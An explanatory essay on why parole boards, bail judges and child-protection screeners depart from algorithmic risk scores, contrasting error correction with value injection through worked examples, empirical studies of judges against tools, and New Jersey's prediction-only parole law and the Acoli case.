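# Error correction or added values: what human overseers contribute when they depart from a risk score

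## How one departure from a risk score can have four different causes

Parole is the release of a prisoner before the sentence ends, on conditions that a parole officer supervises. A judge sets the sentence, and a parole board, usually a small panel of appointees, later decides whether the prisoner may serve the rest of it outside prison. Before voting, many boards look at a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or, for a defendant awaiting trial, to miss a court date. A fixed rule or a statistical model computes the score from recorded facts such as age and previous convictions.

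The score rarely decides the case. A board, a judge or, in some countries, a minister can decide against it, and whoever has that authority is the overseer. A departure is a decision that differs from the one the score or guideline indicates (much of the literature calls this an "override"). Some people think overseers should depart from the score to correct its mistakes, while others think they should do so to bring in considerations no forecast contains, such as the punishment a person deserves or the interests of the victim. This disagreement can stay hidden for a long time, because when a board refuses somebody with a low score, the entry in the record is the same whatever the board's reason was.

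### What the board decides and what the score predicts

Under American parole law, boards usually have to consider a question that sounds like a forecast, along with other questions. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025), a survey of 35 states for the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, found that 24 of them have boards consider whether there is a reasonable probability that the applicant will obey the law, or use a similar standard. All 35 also require the board to consider the seriousness of the crime, the applicant's criminal history, or both. Most boards use a risk tool at some stage, generally as advice. In Hawaii, however, the board must grant parole to an applicant whom the tool rates low-risk, unless the applicant meets certain criteria or the board can show good cause to refuse.

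The Virginia Parole Board openly mixes the questions. Its *Policy Manual* (2006) lists fourteen headings of factors to guide the decision, including the facts of the offence, conduct in prison, plans for release, information from victims, and whether release would harm institutional discipline. Risk assessment data shares one heading with psychological tests. Since 1992 the board has also had a non-binding guidelines model with four components (risk, time served, major infractions and "auxiliary information").

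Most risk scores are simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, report that most tools in use rest on older statistical methods and very few on machine learning. To build a statistical tool, the developer takes records of people whom courts or boards released, notes which of them were rearrested or reconvicted, and finds the weights on recorded facts that best separate those people from the rest. The resulting scores are useful but far from perfect. Across studies of six pretrial tools, the AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, ran from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who went on to fail above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

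Calibration matters more for what follows. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 6 in every 100 people with a score of 6% reoffend. Few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, and they count rearrests or reconvictions, which leaves out unreported crimes. The example below makes the favorable assumption that the score is calibrated.

Even a calibrated score leaves things out. It does not use private information, meaning facts that only the overseer knows, such as remorse or a gang tattoo that a judge may notice but the database does not record. It also does not set a threshold, the level of risk above which the overseer refuses release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and answer that the choice is normative rather than empirical. Finally, the score omits non-predictive values, which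 are reasons for or against release that do not depend on what the person will do next. These include retribution and general deterrence, which courts ordinarily weigh, as well as mercy, public confidence and desert, meaning the punishment a person deserves given the seriousness of the offence and their blame for it.

### Two accounts of what the overseer is for

The first account is error correction, which permits a departure only if it makes the prediction, and so the decision, more accurate. The idea goes back to Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. His 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared the forecasts of clinicians with those of formulas and found that the formulas generally did at least as well. Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the movies tonight, and then somebody learns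 that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare to show up in the data behind the formula, so it doesn't account for them, and any sensible person would drop the forecast.

In this story the human adds a fact and makes no value judgment. The fact bears directly on the predicted event and is strong enough to outweigh everything in the formula, and anyone can check afterwards whether the professor stayed home. Error correction is appealing as a rule for officials mostly because people can see when the overseer has failed at it.

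Overseers often fail to improve on a formula. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes experiments in which people saw a formula's answer and could then try to improve on it. In one, participants had to pick the winner of a baseball award and were told, correctly, that a simple rule about team standings picked the winner 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less, and both groups did worse than the rule alone. Experts see too many "broken legs", the unusual facts that would justify overriding a formula. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tested people's use of a formula's answer in only a few settings, none of which was a parole hearing.

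The second account is value injection. An overseer may depart from a score because of a consideration that is not predictive, even if the prediction is right. People can agree that the professor will go to the movies and still disagree about whether the professor *ought* to go with forty exam papers unmarked. Similarly, a perfect forecast of reoffending would not settle how long a murderer should serve or how much the wishes of the victim's family should count. If the law requires a parole board to decide those questions, a board that always followed the score would neglect part of its job.

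The accounts overlap more than their labels suggest. Defenders of value injection accept that an overseer may depart from a score because of a decisive fact it omits, as in the "broken leg" case. Defenders of error correction can agree that desert matters but hold that the judge already counted it in the sentence, so a parole board that weighs it again counts it twice. New Jersey once tried to base a parole law on that argument. The two sides disagree about a narrower class of cases, in which the overseer accepts the forecast but refuses release anyway.

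### One refusal and four calculations

Suppose a board counts a serious reoffence as 10 units of harm and continued detention as 1. If *p* is the probability of a serious reoffence, the expected harm of release is 10*p*. The board refuses release when 10*p* exceeds 1, so its threshold is 10%. At that level of risk, it would detain up to ten people to prevent one serious reoffence. For one prisoner, the score gives *p* = 6%. The expected harm of release is 0.6, which is less than 1, so following the score would mean release, but the board refuses.

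| Cause of the refusal | The overseer's sum | Reoffending rate expected on release |
|---|---|---|
| Private information raises *p* to 15% | 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 | 15% |
| Mistaken belief that *p* is 15% | 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 | 6% |
| Different threshold: a reoffence costs 20 | 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 | 6% |
| Added weight of 0.5 for seriousness | 10 × 0.06 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 6% |

Every sum comes out above 1, and the prisoner stays in prison.

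**Private information.** Suppose the board has a letter in which the prisoner plans to rejoin an old gang, and the risk really is 15%. A score of 6% can still be accurate for the whole group of people who receive it, even though the board knows more about some of them. Take 100 people with that score, of whom 6 would reoffend. If there is a letter like this for 20 of them, and their risk is 15%, they account for 3 of the expected reoffences. The other 80 account for the remaining 3, a rate of 3.75%.

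A departure can also come from a **mistaken belief**. The board may have misread the letter, or been put off by a sullen manner at interview. To the board, this feels exactly like having private information. The best-known evidence is a Pennsylvania study by John Carroll and others, described by Dawes and colleagues. Interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners in 1977 and 1978 and rated their prospects under supervision, their risk of future crime and their potential for assault. The board made final decisions in 743 cases, granted parole in 84.7% of them, and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. Within a year, about a quarter of the parolees had failed in some way. None of the ratings predicted any of the outcomes; the largest correlation was 0.06. A formula using only offence type, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules did better, though still poorly, with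 a correlation of 0.22.

The interviewers had those three facts in front of them. The study followed only the people whom the board released, so the interviewers may have been good at spotting the worst risks, whom the board refused to release. Dawes and colleagues dismiss this objection as speculation, but it has some merit, because removing the worst cases does weaken a correlation among the rest. However, the board refused only about 15%, and the interviewers showed no skill at predicting outcomes among the other 85%, so their judgment cannot have been precise.

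**Different threshold.** A board that gives a serious reoffence a weight of 20 accepts that the risk is 6% but thinks 6% is too high. It would detain up to twenty people to prevent one serious reoffence, while the original board would stop at ten. This is a value judgment, because no amount of data on reoffending could show which board is right. It is still only a judgment about risk, because the weight is multiplied by *p*. If *p* were zero, even the strictest board of this kind would release the prisoner. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret ideological differences between lenient and severe judges in much this way, as a preference for one kind of error over the other.

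The threshold case doesn't fit either account neatly. A strict error-correction account rules out the departure because the departure doesn't improve the forecast. But this assumes that somebody with authority had set the trade-off at 10. If no legislature or agency has done so, the board must choose a trade-off before it can derive a recommendation from the score.

**Seriousness.** The last board adds 0.5 because the original crime was serious. Unlike the weight given to a possible reoffence, this amount does not shrink as *p* falls. If it were above 1, the board would refuse release however low the score was.

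The two value judgments cannot be distinguished, even in principle, from this one prisoner's case, because 20*p* and 10*p* + 0.5 both pass 1 when *p* reaches 5%. Telling them apart requires comparing prisoners. A board that only fears reoffending more will apply the 5% line to burglars and murderers alike, provided it fears the same reoffence from both, while a board that weighs seriousness will vary the line with the crime already committed. That condition may not hold in practice, because a board may expect a murderer who reoffends to do something worse than a burglar would. The gravity of the old crime then properly enters the sum as part of a forecast.

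An auditor who knew only the original weights would miss most of these differences. At a true risk of 6%, a refusal does 1 unit of harm and prevents an expected 0.6, so the auditor records the same net loss of 0.4 for the mistaken board, the cautious board and the board that weighs seriousness. Under its own weights, the board that weighs seriousness gained 0.1. An omitted payoff is an aim that the decision-maker pursues but that is missing from the measure used to judge the decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put it first among the obstacles to comparing judges with algorithms. They argue that a decision to detain is not a forecast, and that researchers who treat it as one will count every non-predictive reason as a mistake.

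Outcomes would at least separate real private information from the other causes, since the prisoner's risk would be 15% if the information were real and 6% otherwise. But the board refused release, so nobody will find out what the prisoner would have done. This is the selective labels problem, and it is worst for the departures that need checking.

Causes can also combine, sometimes in ways that make decisions worse. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024), a theoretical paper, proves that whoever delegates a decision can end up worse off when the human decision-maker becomes better informed. Suppose the official rule is to release anyone whose risk is below 10%, but a cautious overseer uses a threshold of 5%. Knowing only that a group of people each have a score of 4%, the overseer releases them all, as the official rule intends. If the overseer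 then learns, accurately, that a quarter of the group are at 7% and the rest at 3%, the overseer refuses to release that quarter, although the official rule would release them. The overseer's decisions are now worse by the official measure, even though they rest on better forecasts. Treating departures as error correction assumes that better forecasts lead to better decisions, which is safe only when the overseer and the rule share a threshold.

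Of the refusals in the table, error correction justifies only the one that rests on private information. Value injection also justifies the one that rests on seriousness, provided that the overseer's mandate includes seriousness. The mandate is the rule stating which questions an overseer may decide and which reasons may support a departure. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites several studies in which judges made more punitive decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. That disparity could come from a mistaken belief about risk or from a harsher standard, and no serious version of value injection would accept either. Value injection therefore needs a list of the values an overseer may apply.

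### The reasons Virginia's board gave in 2025

According to the Virginia Parole Board's *Annual Consideration/Reason Statistics*, the board considered 2,609 cases in 2025 and granted parole in 32, or about 1.2%. In August and September it granted none. Virginia ended parole for most crimes committed from 1995 onwards. According to the board's *About the Parole Board*, those still eligible are mainly people with older crimes, along with some whom a jury sentenced before June 2000 and some who have served at least twenty years for crimes they committed as juveniles. Many must have grown old in prison for very serious crimes. Age usually lowers the risk of reoffending but doesn't change how serious the crime was, so low risk and a serious crime are likely to occur together more often here than in most prison populations.

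The Virginia parole board's top reason for refusing parole is the serious nature and circumstances of the offence. The second is "Release at this time would diminish seriousness of crime", which led the monthly lists in five months of the year, and the third is that the prisoner should serve more of the sentence. The board explains the first reason in terms of the harm done, the magnitude of the crime and its impact on the victim and community, all of which are in the past. The "diminish" reason concerns what a release would express about the crime, and it would apply equally to a prisoner whom everyone knew to be harmless. Other boards also consider this. Wang counted six boards whose guidelines ask whether release would "depreciate" or "diminish" the seriousness of the offence.

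Reasons further down the list are predictive. The board says that earlier failures under supervision indicate that the prisoner is unlikely to comply with conditions of release, and that a history of violence indicates probable future violence. An extensive criminal record could serve as a prediction or as a judgment of blame. The risk score appears only among the reasons for *granting* parole, where "Risk assessment score low" is ninth. Non-predictive reasons can favour release too, such as "No victim opposition", which appears in four of the monthly lists.

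These records are poor evidence of how often the board departs from risk scores. The board publishes no totals for each reason and no scores for the people it refused, so nobody can tell from the list how many low-risk prisoners it turned down. A member may also use a stock phrase about seriousness to avoid defending a hunch about danger. The Virginia Parole Board's *Parole Decisions for September, 2025, with Reasons* (2025) includes one case in which three members voted to refuse parole and one voted to grant it. The dissenter may have judged the risk to be lower than the others did, tolerated more risk, or thought the prisoner had served enough time, but the vote doesn't show which.

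### Why one-sided departures leave the cause open

Departures often run mostly in one direction. Wang's survey includes monthly figures from Alabama and West Virginia, where parole boards granted parole far less often than their guidelines recommended in every month on record for 2023 or 2024. If overseers were only correcting errors, one might expect departures in both directions, so it is natural to suspect that something other than forecasting is involved.

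That expectation doesn't always hold. Suppose a board has perfectly accurate letters about the 100 people with a score of 6%, aims only to prevent reoffending, and applies the official threshold. It refuses the 20 whose risk is 15%. The letters also show that the other 80 have a lower risk than their score, but they were already due for release, so their outcomes don't change. The record shows 20 departures, all towards refusal. A board that uses private information honestly will therefore look harsh where most scores lie below the threshold and lenient where most lie above it.

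A better check is to look at people scored just above the threshold. If the score is calibrated, accurate extra information can't raise everyone's estimated risk, so it should bring some of these people below the threshold and lead the overseer to release them. An overseer who never does so is probably not acting on private information alone. But they could still be systematically overestimating danger, giving more weight to the harm of reoffending, or taking the seriousness of the offence into account, since each of these pushes towards refusal at every score.

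Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that if every recorded characteristic of a defendant may affect what the judge wants, then any pattern of release and detention is consistent with a judge who forecasts accurately and pursues some aim. The same holds if we assume nothing about what detained people would have done if released. Statistical tests can separate the causes only with an assumption about the judge's aims. Such an assumption is easiest to find for bail judges whose law gives them a single aim.

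## Bail judges whose law names a single aim

A bail judge decides, within days of an arrest, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Defendants are still presumed innocent, so what they deserve has no obvious place in the decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where the law lets judges consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, which means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The judges' instructions rule out other grounds, such as a defendant's refusal to admit guilt. On paper, therefore, they can't refuse release merely because the charge is serious.

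The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The scores add up points for facts such as age at first arrest, previous convictions and pending charges. Defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, automatically got a recommendation of detention. Everyone else got a recommendation of release, often with regular check-ins.

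Judges could depart from the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention. In every hundred cases, there were roughly ten harsh departures and eight lenient ones. Unlike the parole boards of Alabama and West Virginia, these judges departed in both directions, as one might expect if they were correcting errors.

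They had some private information to do it with, since the report also listed the defendant's address, telephone number, race and gender, a description of the charges, and any warnings from a pretrial officer. But judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything there. They therefore had less information than a parole board that interviews a prisoner.

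### Comparing judge and tool at the same release rate

A strict judge should see less misconduct among released defendants than a lenient one, simply because the strict judge releases fewer risky people. Comparing raw misconduct rates would therefore make strictness look like skill. To avoid this, Angelova and colleagues adjust the tool's cut-off for each judge so that the tool would release the same share of defendants as the judge did.

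Suppose 100 defendants come before a judge, and the tool's cut-off would release 85 of them. The judge is stricter and releases 75. The researchers lower the cut-off until it would also release 75, the ones with the lowest scores. If the judge ranked defendants by risk in the same order as the tool and only used a lower threshold, the two groups of 75 would contain the same people and have the same misconduct rate. If the rates differ, the judge must have swapped some people, detaining a few with lower scores and releasing a few with higher ones. Suppose 9 of the tool's 75 would have committed misconduct, and 12 of the judge's 75 did. The rates are 12% and 16%, so the swaps raised the misconduct rate by 4 percentage points.

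In symbols, if judge *j* releases a share *R* of defendants, the measure is *M*(*j*) − *M*(tool, *R*), where *M* is the misconduct rate among the people released. A positive number means the judge's departures made the decisions less accurate.

This comparison removes differences of threshold but leaves the other causes of a departure in place. Useful private information lowers the judge's rate, and a mistaken belief raises it. Weighing the seriousness of the charge also raises it, because the judge will then detain some low-risk people on grave charges and release higher-risk people on petty ones. The researchers can treat the difference as a matter of accuracy only because the law names a single aim. They warn that the method is hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once, as Virginia judges did when they were lenient to young defendants. Estimates of how well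 New York's parole board picks people for release have the same problem.

### Estimating what detained people would have done

The judge's results come directly from court records. The tool's results are only partly observable because it would have released some people whom the judge detained, and no one knows how they would have behaved. This is the selective labels problem. The share of judges who do worse than the tool could range from 0%, if every detained person would have failed, to 98%, if every one would have behaved perfectly.

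The duty roster makes a better estimate possible. About 60 judges rotate through a court that runs day and night, and defendants get whichever judge is on shift. People arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random, so among them, each judge's defendants should be about equally risky on average.

The researchers start with everyone whose score is at or below some cut-off. One judge might release 80% of this group, another 90% and another 99%. For each judge, the researchers plot the misconduct rate among the people released against the release rate. They fit a straight line through these points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate from releasing everyone in the group, which is what the tool would have done with that cut-off. This method doesn't require guessing what any particular detained person would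 have done. The researchers then repeat it for other cut-offs.

The estimates were 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those with a recommendation of release. The straight line is an assumption, but it doesn't have to extend far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, and used bounds for the defendants whom that judge detained, the main result barely changed.

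### Most judges did worse than the tool

The judges' departures raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges had more misconduct than the tool would have produced at the same release rate, and 10% had less. Both figures also appear in the later version by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies* (2025). The researchers estimate that using the tool alone at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, including missed court dates.

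Nearly 70% of judges also did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. Random release would produce a misconduct rate of 14.7%, the average for all defendants, whatever share went free. Among the defendants the judges actually released, the rate was 15.9%. Since 83% of defendants went free, those figures imply that only about 9% of those jailed would have committed misconduct, so the judges tended to jail the safer defendants.

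That last inference is fragile. If the true average for everybody were one point higher, well within the margin of error, the figure for people in jail would be nearly 15%, and the judges would look merely unselective. The share of judges who do worse than random release is also uncertain. Its standard error is 14 points, so it could plausibly be anything from about 40% to 97%. The finding that most judges do worse than the tool is much firmer, with a standard error of 6 points. However, the tool itself beats random release by only 0.9 of a point at its own cut-off.

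Money bail probably explains part of the result. The researchers count people who can't pay their bail as detained, and the report gave judges no information about a defendant's finances. The weaker judges set money bail more often and did particularly badly when they set it. Some apparent errors in predicting misconduct may therefore be errors in predicting who can pay.

### What the better judges did differently

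To compare judges, the researchers labelled a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%. This standard is generous, so the group isn't the same as the 10% of judges who beat the tool. High-skill judges departed from recommendations about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, gender, race, party and legal training made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be high-skill, although that estimate is imprecise.

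The groups seem to differ in how they use private information. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts behind the score. The model works like a judge who follows the group's usual habits and ignores everything else in the file. Compared with the model of their own group, high-skill judges did better and low-skill judges did worse. Low-skill judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release defendants whose reports contained a pretrial officer's warning, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail, and less to demographic facts, especially race.

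This looks like error correction by the minority of judges who are good at it, but these high-skill judges were also more likely to order supervision, by 12.8 points at the same score, and drug or alcohol conditions, by 9.3 points. If treatment works, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct because treatment lowers the risk, even if the judge is no better at forecasting. The error-correction account can cover this if there is a separate forecast for release with treatment, but the tool did not provide one.

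Low-skill judges also reacted badly to shocking cases. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts and then recovered. Usually a different judge had released the person arrested. The drop came from the low-skill judges. It was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released barely changed.

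Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event, which would mean the judges misjudged risk. Judges could also have feared being named in the next such story, which would lead them to detain people at lower levels of risk for a while without changing their forecasts. That stricter standard should reduce misconduct among the people still released, so the first explanation fits better with the finding that misconduct didn't change. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the second.

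Judges who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second half, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the good ones reliably. A court that let the best judges depart freely and held the rest to the tool would therefore often restrict the wrong judges.

### Did the judges have other aims?

These results all assume that judges pursue the aim the law sets. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. If the weaker judges had cared only about violence, they should have looked much better on the last measure. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. The weaker judges also weren't sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who beat the tool on accuracy also tended to treat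 white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike.

A judge might instead apply a softer standard to some defendants, such as the young. The judge's threshold would still be roughly constant among young defendants, so the same-release-rate comparison would work within that group. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and severity of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool, so hidden aims are unlikely to explain the whole result. A judge could still favor some combination of traits that no single grouping would reveal.

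Angelova and colleagues add that a judge who pursued a forbidden aim would still perform poorly under the legal mandate, however good the judge's forecasts were. The case therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because this mandate includes no values for an overseer to add.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) had already encountered the problem of omitted payoffs in New York City, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They compared a machine-learned release rule with judges who worked without an algorithm, and the rule did substantially better. But the judges may have cared most about violent crime, and the rule may have reduced other misconduct while releasing a few dangerous people. Or the judges may have been trying to limit racial disparities in detention.

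The researchers answered by measuring the rule against these other aims. The rule reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities. Because it did better on all of these aims at once, a judge should have preferred its decisions regardless of how much weight they gave to each aim. But this argument applies only to aims that somebody has measured.

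Rambachan also objects that the New York comparison pools all the judges. Conclusions about how judges decide then require that every judge has the same aims, that those aims don't vary with the defendant's characteristics, and that private information doesn't vary from judge to judge.

Rambachan's own test checks, for each judge separately, whether *any* aim within stated limits could make the judge's choices consistent with accurate forecasts. The researcher sets the limits by naming the characteristics that may affect what the judge wants. Race is a common choice, since a judge may hold defendants of one race to a harsher standard. The test then assumes that other characteristics, such as earlier missed court dates, can affect only the judge's forecast.

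Suppose that, among defendants of one race, a judge releases some people with several earlier missed court dates, and 40% of them fail to appear. The judge also detains some people with clean records, of whom at most 25% would have failed to appear, a limit derived from the random assignment of judges. If the judge's forecasts are accurate, the threshold for detention must be at least 40% to explain the releases and at most 25% to explain the detentions, which is impossible. Private information doesn't change this, because the averages hold whatever the judge knew about each individual.

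At least 20% of New York City judges failed this test on data from 2008 to 2013. Passing it does not show that a judge's forecasts are accurate. The result is compatible with the 90% figure from the mid-Atlantic city because Rambachan studies a different court and uses a test that detects only flagrant inconsistencies, since it lets each judge's standard vary by race and relies on upper limits for the people detained.

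| Test | What it compares | What it assumes about the judge's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Each judge with the tool, at the same release rate | The judge wants only to limit misconduct and applies one threshold |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Judges as a group with a machine-learning rule, on several outcomes | The aims are among those measured, and judges share them |
| Rambachan | People a judge released with people the same judge detained | Only the named characteristics, such as race, affect what the judge wants |

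The New York judges' mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, because their forecasts differed too little between the two groups. Rambachan estimates that replacing judges with an algorithm only for those defendants would do at least as well as the existing system. Replacing them for every decision could do up to 25% worse, depending on how one weighs missed court dates against detention. So even where the law names one aim and many judges forecast badly, their errors do not imply that they should be removed altogether.

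### What judges say about their own reasons

In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts about how they use risk scores before trial. All cited the legal standard, which requires them to protect the public and impose the least restrictive conditions that will bring the defendant back to court. But they also described using the scores selectively, for purposes that the standard doesn't mention.

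Some of this depended on workload. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, normally looked for the reasons behind a high score, but found scores most useful when there was no time to read the file. Other departures sound like error correction. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a defendant with a low score who was accused of using an extended gun magazine. Weapons were not a factor in the score, so the judge may have had good reason to predict a higher risk. Yet Judge Garcia told the court that the nature of the charge outweighed the score, and that could equally be a judgment about seriousness. Esthappan found that many judges used their moral views of particular charges to decide when a score was legitimate.

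Politics also mattered. Judges in one county had a rule named after the local newspaper, which one of them defined as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow". A judge who releases somebody against a high score may face public anger if that person commits a crime, but detaining somebody with a low score carries no comparable risk. This gives judges a reason to override the score in favour of detention that has nothing to do with better information, and no sensible mandate would include it as a value.

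A score can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. Judge Hall admitted to citing the score when a victim wanted a defendant locked up and the judge had decided otherwise. Citing the score helped keep a non-predictive value out of the decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides some quantitative support. In a natural experiment where bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, which fits Judge Hall's account well.

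The interviews leave the finding of poor performance intact but make it less certain that poor forecasting is the whole cause. They come from other courts and record what judges say about themselves, and Esthappan did not measure whether selective use changed who went free. Fear of headlines about violent crime also explains the mid-Atlantic findings poorly, because judges with that fear should at least have been good at preventing violent arrests. However, judges may detain people whose release would look bad, whatever their actual risk, and grouping cases by severity of charge would catch only some of that.

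### Child-protection workers and faulty scores

Workers who screen calls about suspected child maltreatment also see a risk score when they decide whether a report needs investigation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a hotline where the tool had calculated some scores incorrectly. Workers were more likely to override a recommendation based on a miscalculated score, according to the summary in an earlier version of Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's paper (2022).

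This is good evidence for error correction, and in one respect clearer than the evidence from bail. The fault lay in the calculation, so the researchers could identify a bad score without knowing what later happened to the child or deciding how much risk justifies an investigation. The case resembles Meehl's broken leg because the workers noticed a problem with a particular forecast. The bail judges were mostly trying to improve on a score that was working as designed, which is harder. However, workers who catch faulty scores may also override many sound ones, and Angelova and colleagues note that the hotline study can't measure how much the workers' discretion changed the overall accuracy of decisions.

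Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a field experiment on child-protection screening in which human involvement narrowed disparities between groups of families. Either account could explain this result. If the score exaggerated the danger in some families, workers who recognized this would narrow the gap by correcting errors. If the score was right, but workers were unwilling to investigate one group so much more often than another, they would narrow the gap by adding a value of their own. Outcomes for children with high scores whom the workers chose not to investigate should show which account is right. If those children later come to harm no more often than other children whose cases the workers closed, the workers were correcting the score. If they come to harm more often, the workers accepted extra risk to some children in order to treat families more equally, and they would need a mandate that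 allows this.

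## New Jersey's attempt to limit its parole board to prediction

A law with a single aim is harder to apply to parole than to bail. Everyone who comes before a parole board has been convicted, often of murder, and many people think the crime should still affect the decision. In 1979 New Jersey nevertheless limited its parole board to one question, whether the prisoner was likely to commit another crime. Judges have had to enforce the limit several times since, over the board's objections.

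### How two questions became one

According to the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Krug v. State Parole Board* (2025), the state's Parole Act of 1948 allowed release only if the board was satisfied that the prisoner was reasonably likely to live within the law and that release was compatible with the welfare of society. To assess the second condition, board members considered whether the prisoner had served enough time to meet society's need for punishment, given the seriousness of the crime.

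In 1979 the legislature adopted a new criminal code with longer and more definite sentences, including minimum terms that prisoners had to serve before they could apply for parole. Judges would now decide how much punishment was adequate, so the legislature took that question away from the board. (Other states, including New York, still let their boards weigh the seriousness of the crime for its own sake.) The new Parole Act required release at the date of eligibility unless a preponderance of the evidence showed a "substantial likelihood" of a new crime. It also moved the burden of proof to the state from prisoners, who had previously had to show that they were fit for release.

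The test combines a threshold of risk, "substantial likelihood", with a standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence, which means that something is more likely true than not. If *p* is the prisoner's risk of committing a new crime and *t* is the threshold, the board may refuse parole only when it is more likely than not that *p* exceeds *t*. The legislature did not specify a value for *t*. In *Sundiata Acoli v. New Jersey State Parole Board* (2022), the New Jersey Supreme Court placed it somewhere between a bare probability and a certainty, and called it "a fairly high predictive bar".

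The threshold is the same whatever crime the board fears, so the board should keep a prisoner who will almost certainly shoplift and release one with a 5% chance of killing somebody. The cautious board in the earlier example, which counted a serious reoffence as 20 units of harm instead of 10, could not use that weight in New Jersey. The 1979 Act therefore took away the board's value judgments about how much punishment the crime deserves and how much risk is too much.

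### No weight for public outrage

Thomas Trantino murdered two police officers in 1963. The state later commuted his death sentence to life imprisonment. The board refused him parole more than five times over twenty years, and his appeals produced most of the rules that New Jersey courts now apply. In 1982 the state's Supreme Court held that public outrage "is to be given no weight in a parole decision". This follows from limiting the board to prediction, since other people's anger is no guide to what a prisoner will do. The law of England and Wales, by contrast, makes public confidence a criterion in some release decisions.

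In 2001 the court ordered Trantino's release after 37 years in prison. His file held more than fifty psychological evaluations, and the board had relied heavily on the only psychologist who diagnosed borderline personality disorder. The board had also insisted that Trantino recall the details of the shootings, although the court had already accepted that his memory loss was genuine.

The board's regulations still list 24 factors for members to consider, including the facts of the offence, the sentencing judge's reasons, statements from victims and, at number 23, the result of a risk assessment tool. The court has limited the room that this broad list seems to give members to weigh values. It has held that the gravity of the crime cannot be an independent reason to refuse parole, and that progress towards rehabilitation matters only so far as it bears on reoffending. A victim's statement presumably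 also counts only as evidence of danger.

### The Acoli case

In May 1973 a state trooper stopped a car on the New Jersey Turnpike for a broken taillight. The driver, Sundiata Acoli, and his two passengers belonged to the Black Liberation Army, a militant group, and all three carried handguns. In the gunfight that followed, someone shot and killed trooper Werner Foerster, and one of the passengers wounded a second trooper, James Harper. A jury convicted Acoli of murder in 1974, and the court sentenced him to life plus 24 to 30 years. He became eligible for parole in 1993, and the board denied every application he made.

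By his 2016 hearing he was 79, with heart disease and a failing memory. He had gone about twenty years without a disciplinary infraction and completed more than a hundred prison programs. Two psychologists had assessed him for the state. In 2010 Lois Goorwitz put his risk of reoffending at 28%, which she called moderate, and wrote that it was time to consider parole seriously. In 2016 Julia Van Pelt viewed him much less favorably and thought his remorse insincere, but she still rated his risk as low to moderate. These were psychologists' reports, not the output of an algorithm, and the court did not explain how Goorwitz reached her percentage. The case is still relevant here because the board had risk estimates below the legal threshold and refused parole anyway.

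The board questioned Acoli for about six hours, mostly about the shooting. Members asked him at least a dozen times who had killed Foerster, and he answered that he had blacked out and did not know. Near the end, one member asked who he *thought* had done it. He guessed that Harper had shot Foerster by accident, which the ballistic evidence ruled out, and the board held this guess against him as a change of story. Of the transcript's 286 pages, ten concern a hat Acoli wore in 1973 and another he was trying to buy, and three concern his plans for release. The board wrote in its decision that his answers were shallow and rehearsed, and that "concerns remain" that he would commit a crime.

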